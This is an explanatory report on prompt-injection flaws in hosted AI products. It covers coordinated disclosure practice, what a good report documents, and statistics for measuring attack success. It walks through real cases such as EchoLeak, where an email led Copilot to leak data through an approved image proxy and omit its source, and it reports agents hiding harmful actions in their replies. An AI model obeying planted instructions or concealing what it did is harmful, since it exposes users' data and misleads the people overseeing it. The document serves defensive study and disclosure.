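# Disclosing Prompt-Injection Flaws in Commercial AI Products, and What Vendors' Sandboxing Claims Guarantee

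## Prompt injection, hosted AI services and how flaws are normally disclosed

Prompt injection is an attack on products built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and generates a reply. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. That text can be in an email, a web page, a calendar entry or a file, and the product only has to read it for the attack to work. Many products now work as agents, in which the model can also search a mailbox, run code or place an order, so a successful attacker can misuse these abilities as well as corrupt an answer.

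Most of these products are hosted services that run on the vendor's machines, so outsiders can neither inspect the software nor keep an old version. Independent researchers still find many of the flaws. They usually tell the vendor in private and publish later, a routine the security field developed for a different kind of software. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through one underlying flaw. Ordinary companies also plant prompts aimed at AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, which had been part of its measures against abuse.

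### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any document the product has fetched as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. David C traces prompt injection to this mixing of sources in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token from everything that came before, and nothing in that process separates commands from material to work on.

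Prompt injection resembles an older weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the program inserts the visitor's text, so the database can never read that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a program tell code from data. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

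Vendors label each passage of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and training is supposed to give each source a different level of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when labelled correctly, and the score was the same when the researchers relabelled everything as user text. One conversation on one open model is limited evidence, but the pattern also held across other models. In 1,000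 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Better labels might narrow that gap. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that they cannot guarantee to close it. Suppose an observer sees the model's internal representation of a passage and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

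P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible observer still guesses wrong 5% of the time. Trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary, so their representations overlap when they enter the model. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it.

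From there they prove that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions to refuse a request or use a tool stay the same when an attacker re-encodes the same content. They consider this property the minimum for a safe agent. The property is narrower than immunity to injection, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem also does not establish how rare failures could become, and it does not cover designs in which a separate program authorises the model's actions.

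Defences inside the model make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), even a perfect boundary would not stop some attacks, because false data, such as a wrong bank account number on an invoice, can misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges, and limiting those privileges with ordinary software.

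### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a visitor to a translation site enters a sentence telling the model to stop translating and write something else, and the site displays what the model writes. The operator has lost control of its product, though often only the attacker sees the result.

Indirect prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. The recruiter has typed nothing unusual and cannot see the line. Most of the flaws that matter for disclosure are indirect, because they harm a user who did nothing wrong.

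A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model produce content that its rules forbid, such as a recipe for napalm. Jailbreaking and prompt injection use overlapping techniques, and some direct injections serve to jailbreak a model. Simon Willison, the developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", nevertheless insists on distinguishing the two in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He has seen other developers assume that prompt injection means jailbreaking and then ignore it, because they think a rude or reckless chatbot embarrasses only the company that made the model.

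### When an injection becomes a security problem

An injection that only makes a summary silly does little damage. An attacker can steal data when a product meets the three conditions Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because an outbound channel is any route by which data can leave, whether or not the vendor intended it. Willison's examples include loading an image and offering the user a link. Security researchers call the theft exfiltration, meaning the movement of data to a place its owner did not approve.

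A flaw in Google's assistant Gemini combined untrusted content, private data and an outbound channel. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security got past Google Calendar's privacy controls. The untrusted content was the description in a calendar invitation. When the target asked an innocent question about the day's schedule, Gemini looked up the target's other meetings and copied a summary of them into a new calendar event, which the attacker could open in many company configurations. The target saw a harmless reply. The flaw was reported privately and no longer worked by the time Miggo's account appeared in January 2026.

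Gemini is supposed to read invitations, look up meetings and create events. That is part of why vendors and researchers still dispute whether a prompt injection is itself a vulnerability or only a way to reach one.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that can delete files or buy goods can also do damage without sending anything out. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the application security project OWASP, on a rule that Meta derived from the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should combine no more than two of the three properties in one session without human approval. Fogel said the trifecta and the rule both help limit damage but are incomplete, because researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two of the properties.

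Vendors often respond to these risks by pointing to a sandbox, an environment that limits what code running inside it can reach. Any type of sandbox can limit the effects of an injection without stopping the model from following the injected instructions.

### Coordinated disclosure and the software it was made for

Coordinated disclosure, called "responsible disclosure" in older texts, means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix, or after an agreed or announced deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has organised such cases since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The vendor is told first because, if the public learns of a flaw before a fix exists, attackers have the advantage until one arrives.

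The disclosure sequence in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* assumes that customers run the product themselves. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor confirms the flaw, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix, which the researcher may check. An advisory follows, giving public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The flaw also gets a CVE, a public identifier that security teams and scanning tools use to track it. Customers install the fix, and the researcher can publish a full account. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates a case, it tries to publish at the same time as the vendor and the researcher, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

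Governments now recommend much the same routine to online services. In July 2026 CISA and the US National Security Agency, with Japanese, Dutch and British partners, issued joint guidance for software manufacturers and online service providers. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests answering a researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days, and letting the researcher test the fix. The agencies want advisories to be readable without a login. They also tell suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw and never mentions it. They are wary of long periods of secrecy because an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

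Advocates of full disclosure take that last point further and publish everything to everyone as early as possible. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended the practice in 2007, arguing that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. Users learn of the danger and can press the vendor to act, but unskilled attackers also get a working method while users still have no remedy. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline keeps some of the pressure on the vendor, who knows the flaw will be published even if it hasn't been fixed.

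### What changes with a hosted AI service

With shipped software, a researcher can keep the vulnerable version, and anyone who doubts the report can install it and test the flaw. Researchers cannot keep a copy of a hosted service, and the vendor can change the model, the instructions around it or a filter at any time without telling anyone. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, point out that users of hosted software often cannot tell which version they are using and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the vendor has fixed it. If an attack stops working, the researcher may not know whether the vendor repaired the flaw or changed something unrelated. Because the earlier version is no longer available to test, most of the evidence has to come from records made before the change.

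CERT/CC notes that a cloud provider can be both the vendor and the party that deploys the fix, so a repair can reach all customers quickly without their installing anything. But an advisory for shipped software exists largely to tell customers to update. When they have nothing to update, the vendor has less practical reason to publish an advisory, and customers may never learn that their data was exposed.

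A model can also respond differently to the same text, so an injection that works once may fail the next time. This is why Willison speaks only of a "very good chance" that an injection will work. If an attack succeeds in one attempt out of five, an engineer at the vendor who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing. Confirming the flaw, which is fairly routine for most conventional bugs, therefore requires the vendor to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

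It can be hard to identify which product a flaw affects. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which is available in several versions and modes through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. If a report names only the model, the vendor can't tell which of these is affected. Some flaws affect several vendors' models, and because recipients do not pass reports on by default, the researcher has to notify each company separately.

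A vendor can fully correct a conventional programming error, but a prompt-injection flaw is harder to fix because its cause lies partly in how the model works. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the many data-theft cases that Willison collected, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This protects users from the reported attack, but the model remains as open to planted instructions as before, and a new feature may give attackers another way to extract data.

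This difficulty was there from the beginning. On 3 May 2022 the AI safety company Preamble privately reported to OpenAI that text supplied to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could override the instructions that came before it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says OpenAI acknowledged the report within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, by its own account, proposed ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. No complete fix followed. In September the researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated the same weakness publicly on Twitter. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same sequence of events. Willison's name for the weakness spread, and Preamble released its report on 22 September. Its researcher Jon Cefalu wrote in a comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2022) that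 Preamble did so because the issue was all over the news and attackers had already used it. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says the flaw remained in place for others to find because there was no quick, easy fix.

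## What a prompt-injection report documents

Preamble's 2022 report concerned a model that could only return text, so a few examples were enough to show the flaw. A product that reads a mailbox and loads web addresses needs a longer report, because the vendor has to reproduce the attack, find the boundary that failed and judge how urgent the repair is. A researcher helps most by tracing the attacker's text from where it enters the product to the harm it does.

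### From the hostile text to the harm

A report begins with where the hostile text enters and who could put it there. Anyone can email an employee, while usually only colleagues can edit an internal web page, so an injection that works by email exposes the company to far more attackers. The researcher also records what makes the product read the text. Some products process every new message, while others retrieve a message only when it matches the user's question.

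The next part lists the data the product looks up, the tools it calls and what it writes. The visible reply is poor evidence of these actions. In the Gemini calendar case, the harmless answer gave no sign of the new event that held the stolen data. If the attack sends data out, the report names the channel it used. If the attack changes an account, for example by deleting a file or adding a forwarding rule, the researcher shows the account's state before and after.

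A prompt-injection report has to show harm to someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws, normally rewards an injection only if it has a security impact on other users. A researcher therefore usually needs two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and has to show that the attacker's injection affected the victim's account.

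The report also lists everything the victim must click or approve. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but no data left until the user clicked the link. If the product shows an approval dialog before it sends a message, the researcher should record exactly what the dialog displays, because a user who sees a harmless description has not knowingly agreed to the theft.

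For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked researchers to explain how they would expect the system to behave. Expected behavior is easier to dispute for an assistant that reads messages and acts on requests than for most software, so it helps to cite the vendor's documentation or a permission setting that the product did not enforce.

### Details peculiar to AI products

Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports) advises researchers reporting a Windows flaw to copy the exact build identifier from the machine. Users of a hosted AI product often have no such identifier, so they have to describe what they can observe of the product in enough detail for the vendor to work out what was running.

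Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, which can determine which law applies. The access route matters because websites and apps may add different instructions and filters to the same model. Most reporting forms either have a field for the model's name alone or provide an open text box for the other details.

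The report includes the account type because it can determine which product is being tested. Microsoft's main Copilot bounty covers personal accounts. In February and March 2026, a separate programme for participants in a hacking event covered Microsoft 365 Copilot on work or school accounts. It listed eleven places where people could use Copilot, from Outlook and Excel to a mobile app. The report also includes connected tools and settings, such as web access, stored memories and any requirement for human approval, since one of these may supply the private data or the outbound channel.

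The researcher notes the time and time zone of every run, because the vendor may change the service between runs. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which a user can get by typing a short command in the chat. The vendor can use the ID to look for the conversation in its records.

The full transcript belongs in the report, including the user's question, the earlier turns and any visible tool calls, because a screenshot of the last reply omits the context that may have caused it. Failed runs belong there too, because readers need them to calculate the attack's success rate. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, for instance, requires an attack on a user's agent to work at least half the time.

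A complete transcript may not prove that data left the product. Models sometimes claim to have run code or sent a message when they haven't, and Microsoft lists reports of a model pretending to run code among those that typically earn no reward. The log of a server the researcher owns is better evidence. The researcher puts an invented secret in the victim's test account, keeps it out of the attack text, and checks whether it arrives in the log. If the secret arrives, the log entry shows that the product sent it, and when.

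The server log is especially valuable when the request starts on the vendor's machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. The research agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the theft could leave no trace in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers.

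Researchers can rarely establish the cause of a flaw in a closed product. Academics consulted by Longpre and colleagues doubted that a reporter could tell whether a behaviour came from training data or from the developer's hidden instructions. Microsoft's older guidance reserved its highest quality rating for reports with a detailed and correct analysis that covered the root cause as far as possible. An outsider can meet that standard more easily for a Windows bug than for a model, so reporters should label any explanation of a model's behaviour as a guess.

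### EchoLeak, from an email to a server log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats and passing it to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak this material and reported the flaw to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

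Ravia (2025) gave the original account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later scholarly case study, sets out what the attacker could and could not reach. Its description of the attack follows Ravia's, so it adds analysis but not a second test.

The attacker needed only to email an employee and had no access to Copilot or the company's network. Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email, which read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to a person.

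When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions and selected sensitive information from everything in its context. Aim Security calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text leads a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The model also followed an instruction to leave the email out of its answer, so the answer did not point the employee to the source.

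Copilot leaked the information by placing it inside a web address in its reply. Microsoft's filter should have removed external links but failed to detect this one, and the browser requested the address automatically when it displayed the reply. The page could load images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The attack exposed the employee and, through the employee, the company. It could reach anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and retrieved files. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it.

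**What the victim had to do.** A report needs to be precise here because versions of the same attack can require different actions, as the researchers' versions did. One required the employee to click a link. Another sent the data through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version required neither a click nor an invitation, but its label, "zero-click", omits a condition. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral list occasional use of Copilot among their assumptions. Ravia's team wrote the email to match many workplace topics and found that questions on various subjects retrieved it, but Ravia gives no success rate.

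Ravia also identifies the model only as GPT-4 and does not date the individual runs. The private report may have contained these details. Without them, an outsider cannot estimate how often the attack would have worked on an ordinary day, and can no longer find out by testing.

Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, according to Reddy and Gujral, and completed a fix on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install. The CVE record and Aim Security's findings became public on 11 June. The copy of the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, labels the entry an exclusively hosted service and has a dash in place of an affected version number.

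Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both treated it as an attack requiring no privileges or user interaction. Microsoft said it had found no exploitation against customers. Outsiders have little way to check this because the relevant logs belong to Microsoft.

### FLARE-AI and the length of a form

Unlike Aim Security, many people who find flaws in AI products have no single obvious recipient for a report and lack the expertise to write a detailed one. To examine the obstacles they face, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included AI developers' staff, security researchers and people from organisations that coordinate disclosure.

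The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had processes for coordinating with other organisations. The table gives seven examples as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026, with ranges where some questions depend on earlier answers. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run reporting programmes for vendors, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

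| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordination with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |

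A "yes" in the last column means only that a process exists, and recipients still do not pass reports on by default. The number of fields is a rough measure of quality because an experienced researcher can put everything the vendor needs into one text box, though a beginner may not know what to include.

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that too many required questions would discourage people from reporting. Recipients of the reports wanted more detail because they have to decide which reports are valid and which to handle first. They considered it critical to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

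Longpre and colleagues built the reporting system FLARE-AI in response, to satisfy both groups with a single form that adapts to the answers. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. A reporter who answers yes to the last is directed to the proper authorities, because possessing such evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. An injection demonstrated only on test accounts would normally lead to the questions for a vulnerability.

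Only six of as many as 30 fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the developer of a model the reporter names. It produces the report in a format that other organisations' systems can read, and by default it keeps no copy on a server.

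*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which coordination centres would label each report and companies would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to a label for one of its Llama models. FLARE-AI instead lets the reporter choose which companies receive the report. The reporter may have good reason to tell only one company before a fix exists.

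A single form saves a researcher from typing the same facts several times, but its effect on triage is less certain. FLARE-AI makes reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistics on repeated runs optional, yet these are the details a vendor most needs for an attack that works only some of the time. A reporter could fill in every required field and still leave the vendor unable to reproduce an injection. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found and helped improve the wording, but Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They also acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so they reduce the risk by not storing reports.

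### When the model, product and tool have different owners

One company may supply the model, another the product around it, and a third the connector that links the product to email or chat. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 48% of model providers and 17% of other AI vendors had a disclosure programme for AI flaws. This gap is a problem for prompt injection because the company that built the product often controls the permissions and outbound channels that turn an injection into a theft. The study recommends that product companies either forward relevant reports to their model provider or name the provider and direct researchers to its policy.

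The report should go first to whoever controls the boundary that failed. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot ran on an OpenAI model, but Microsoft owned the classifier, the link filter, the list of approved sites and the Teams service, and could close the leak without changing the model. Microsoft's bounty rules reflect this division, covering third-party components included in the service but directing researchers to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI.

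An outsider cannot always tell which side of that line a flaw falls on. Repeating the test in another vendor's product helps, if that vendor's rules permit it. If the attack succeeds in several products built on one model, the model's developer has reason to investigate. If it succeeds only where a particular connector is present, the connector's maker is the better recipient for the report. Choosing the wrong programme within a company does little harm, since OpenAI and Microsoft both say they may move a report to another of their programmes. The researcher has to do more when the report belongs with a different company. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties operate, even those under an Anthropic domain, and directs researchers to follow those parties' own procedures.

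A connector's name can mislead readers about who made it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Koi Security found injection flaws in three extensions that link Anthropic's Claude desktop application to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Anthropic made the extensions, so Koi reported the flaws to Anthropic rather than to Google or Apple.

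Responsibility was less clear for a flaw in a Slack connector that Anthropic had published and later stopped maintaining. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* explains that an agent allowed to post in only one private channel could still leak data, because links in its messages triggered automatic requests to outside servers. Anthropic had written the connector, Slack provided the link previews that made those requests, and whoever ran the agent had let it post without supervision. Since no one was maintaining the code, warning current users may protect them sooner than reporting the flaw to Anthropic.

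A flaw in a shared component can require reports to several recipients. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for linking models to tools. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports OX Security's finding that a design choice in MCP's official software kits could let user-controlled input run commands, and that developers who built on the kits inherited the exposure by default. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* provides a reporting route for the specification and the kits, and a separate group handles disclosure questions that do not fit a single code repository. The policy also refers to a list of intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. If the maintainers consider a behaviour intentional, each affected product may need its own report and its own fix.

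CERT/CC can coordinate a case with many vendors, although Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew of this option. A researcher who contacts the companies directly has to check their confidentiality rules first. On HackerOne, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to any third party until it gives written permission. The first report should therefore name the other companies that appear to be affected and ask for permission to contact them. Otherwise one vendor may fix its product and agree to publication before another vulnerable vendor has heard about the flaw.

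## Measuring whether an attack works from outside the service

A researcher testing a hosted product sees the replies, some of the tool calls, and whatever reaches their own accounts and servers. Some of these observations are much stronger evidence than others that an attack worked. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, the researcher also has to decide how many times to run an attack and what it means when the attack stops working.

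### A ladder of evidence

Evidence of an injection gets stronger as the effects move further from the chat window.

| Observation | What it establishes | Security impact |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats or follows a planted instruction in its reply | Untrusted text reached the model and changed the answer | None, unless the false answer would itself harm the user |
| The product calls a tool because of the planted text | The text can cause an action | Depends on the tool and on what the user approved |
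| Invented test data reaches a server the researcher controls | Data can leave through an outbound channel | Yes: a leak |
| Text planted from one test account affects another test account | An attacker can reach someone else | Yes, if the effect is a leak or an unwanted change |

An attack that changes a product's answer does not necessarily make the product act. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested attacks on seven browser agents, some meant to alter the agent's answer and others to change something in an application. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacks achieved 41% of the answer goals but only 8% of the application goals. Against GPT-5.5, they achieved 81% and 29%.

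A tool call is better evidence, although its importance varies. An unrequested search of the user's calendar does little harm by itself, while a forwarded email may do a lot. The researcher should confirm the effect outside the chat, for example by checking the sent folder.

A request that reaches the researcher's server without the test data shows that an outbound channel exists but does not prove a leak. Using a different secret for each run lets the researcher distinguish a new request from a delayed or repeated one, and a control run without the injection shows whether the product would have made the request anyway. Chen and colleagues included such a control in their data by pairing every attacked web page with a clean copy.

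The steps do not always occur in this order, since deleting a colleague's file requires no outbound channel. The most convincing demonstration of data theft combines the last two steps by sending the server a secret that only the victim's test account can read. The report should also state whether the two accounts belong to the same tenant (one customer's separate account or workspace on a shared service), because a leak between tenants breaks a boundary that every customer relies on.

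### Why the model's own account proves nothing

A language model describes its environment by predicting text, so a detailed answer about which files exist or whether the network is open may be invented. The answer can still suggest what to test next. To check whether the product opened a file, a researcher can put a random string in the file and see whether the string comes back, since the model could not have guessed it.

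An AI product's denial is equally weak evidence. ChatGPT has denied a data transfer that had taken place, and an attacker can design the attack so that the model gives a false account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition that tested this kind of concealment. In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge checked whether its final reply hid the action. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each of the 13 models.

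Asking a model whether a page contains an attack doesn't reliably show whether the attack will work on that model. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test.

### What a handful of runs can establish

Suppose an attack works in six of ten runs. The observed success rate is 60%, but the long-run rate could be well above or below that. One common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, whose two ends are

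[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Sixty successes in a hundred give the same observed rate but a narrower interval, from about 50% to 69%.

When every run fails, the useful figure is the highest success rate that is still plausible. An attack with a true success rate of r has a (1 − r)³⁰ chance of failing 30 times in a row, which equals 5% when r is about 9.5%. So an attack that works nearly one time in ten could still fail all 30 runs. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates the highest plausible rate.

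An attacker may need only one success. The probability of at least one in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

so an attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability 99.4%.

This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Published success rates often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With a 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula predicts about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

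The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest, the average is 5%, but a hundred attempts on each target will break only half of them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests, shows a similar pattern. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one should have succeeded in each scenario, but in nine scenarios all 200 failed.

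The simple formula fits better when a researcher repeats one fixed text against one product, provided each run starts in a fresh conversation. Researchers should also choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping at the first success inflates the reported rate. Trying fifty wordings and reporting only the best one also inflates it, so researchers should rerun the chosen wording and report only the new runs.

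### Why a threshold does not measure danger

A reproducibility threshold, such as the 50% that OpenAI (2026) requires, helps vendors triage reports, or sort them by validity and urgency. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who runs it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 5% of the time, the reviewer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. A vendor with a long queue therefore has good reason to prefer reports of attacks that work more often.

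However, small tests are an unreliable way to check whether an attack meets such a threshold. In ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and so appearing to qualify. An attack with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of falling short.

Even a precise success rate doesn't measure how many people the attacker can reach. Anthropic's system card points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each one and the attack works 5% of the time, the attacker can expect about 50 victims. An engineer who tried the same attack ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time.

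A success rate also doesn't measure how much each successful attack harms the victim. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured five attacks on an agent, ranging from a harmless email to the theft and deletion of files followed by a ransom demand, and found widely different success rates. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* warns that a low success rate for large-scale data theft is no reason to disregard that attack.

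### Repeated and adaptive attacks

Sending the same text repeatedly measures how much the model's responses vary. A real attacker can also revise the text after each failure, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Most recent studies have found that adaptive attacks succeed far more often than a fixed test would indicate.

CAISI's experiments, first published in January 2025, covered both cases on agents running an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff repeated the five attacks 25 times each. They also developed new attacks for the model on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which guards against choosing an attack that works only on the practice tasks. *IterInject* (2026) describes a tool that uses feedback from the target to rewrite failed injections, tested on 248 cases for each of four models. Chen and colleagues started with injections mostly taken from real websites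 and allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. *SIEVE* (2025) proposes a defence and tests it against an attacker that knew the defence's rules but rewrote each injection only once.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, same attacks repeated | 57% | 80% within 25 attempts |
| CAISI, attacks written for the model | 11% | 81% |
| *IterInject*, all four models | 2% | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues, range across seven agents | 0.5–4% | 31–95% within 64 attempts |
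| *SIEVE*, one informed rewrite | 5.9% | 7.5% |

The small rise in the *SIEVE* test may reflect a good defence, a weak attacker or both, since an attacker with only one rewrite cannot learn from failure. But learning from failure does not always help. In early ten-turn jailbreak tests, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that an attacker who learned from each failure did no better than one who repeated the first step independently.

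These rates also depend on the attacker. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 rose from 9% to 57%.

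The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates are comparable only when they estimate the same thing, with matching assumptions about the attacker, what counts as success and how attempts are combined. They liken a mismatch to comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate.

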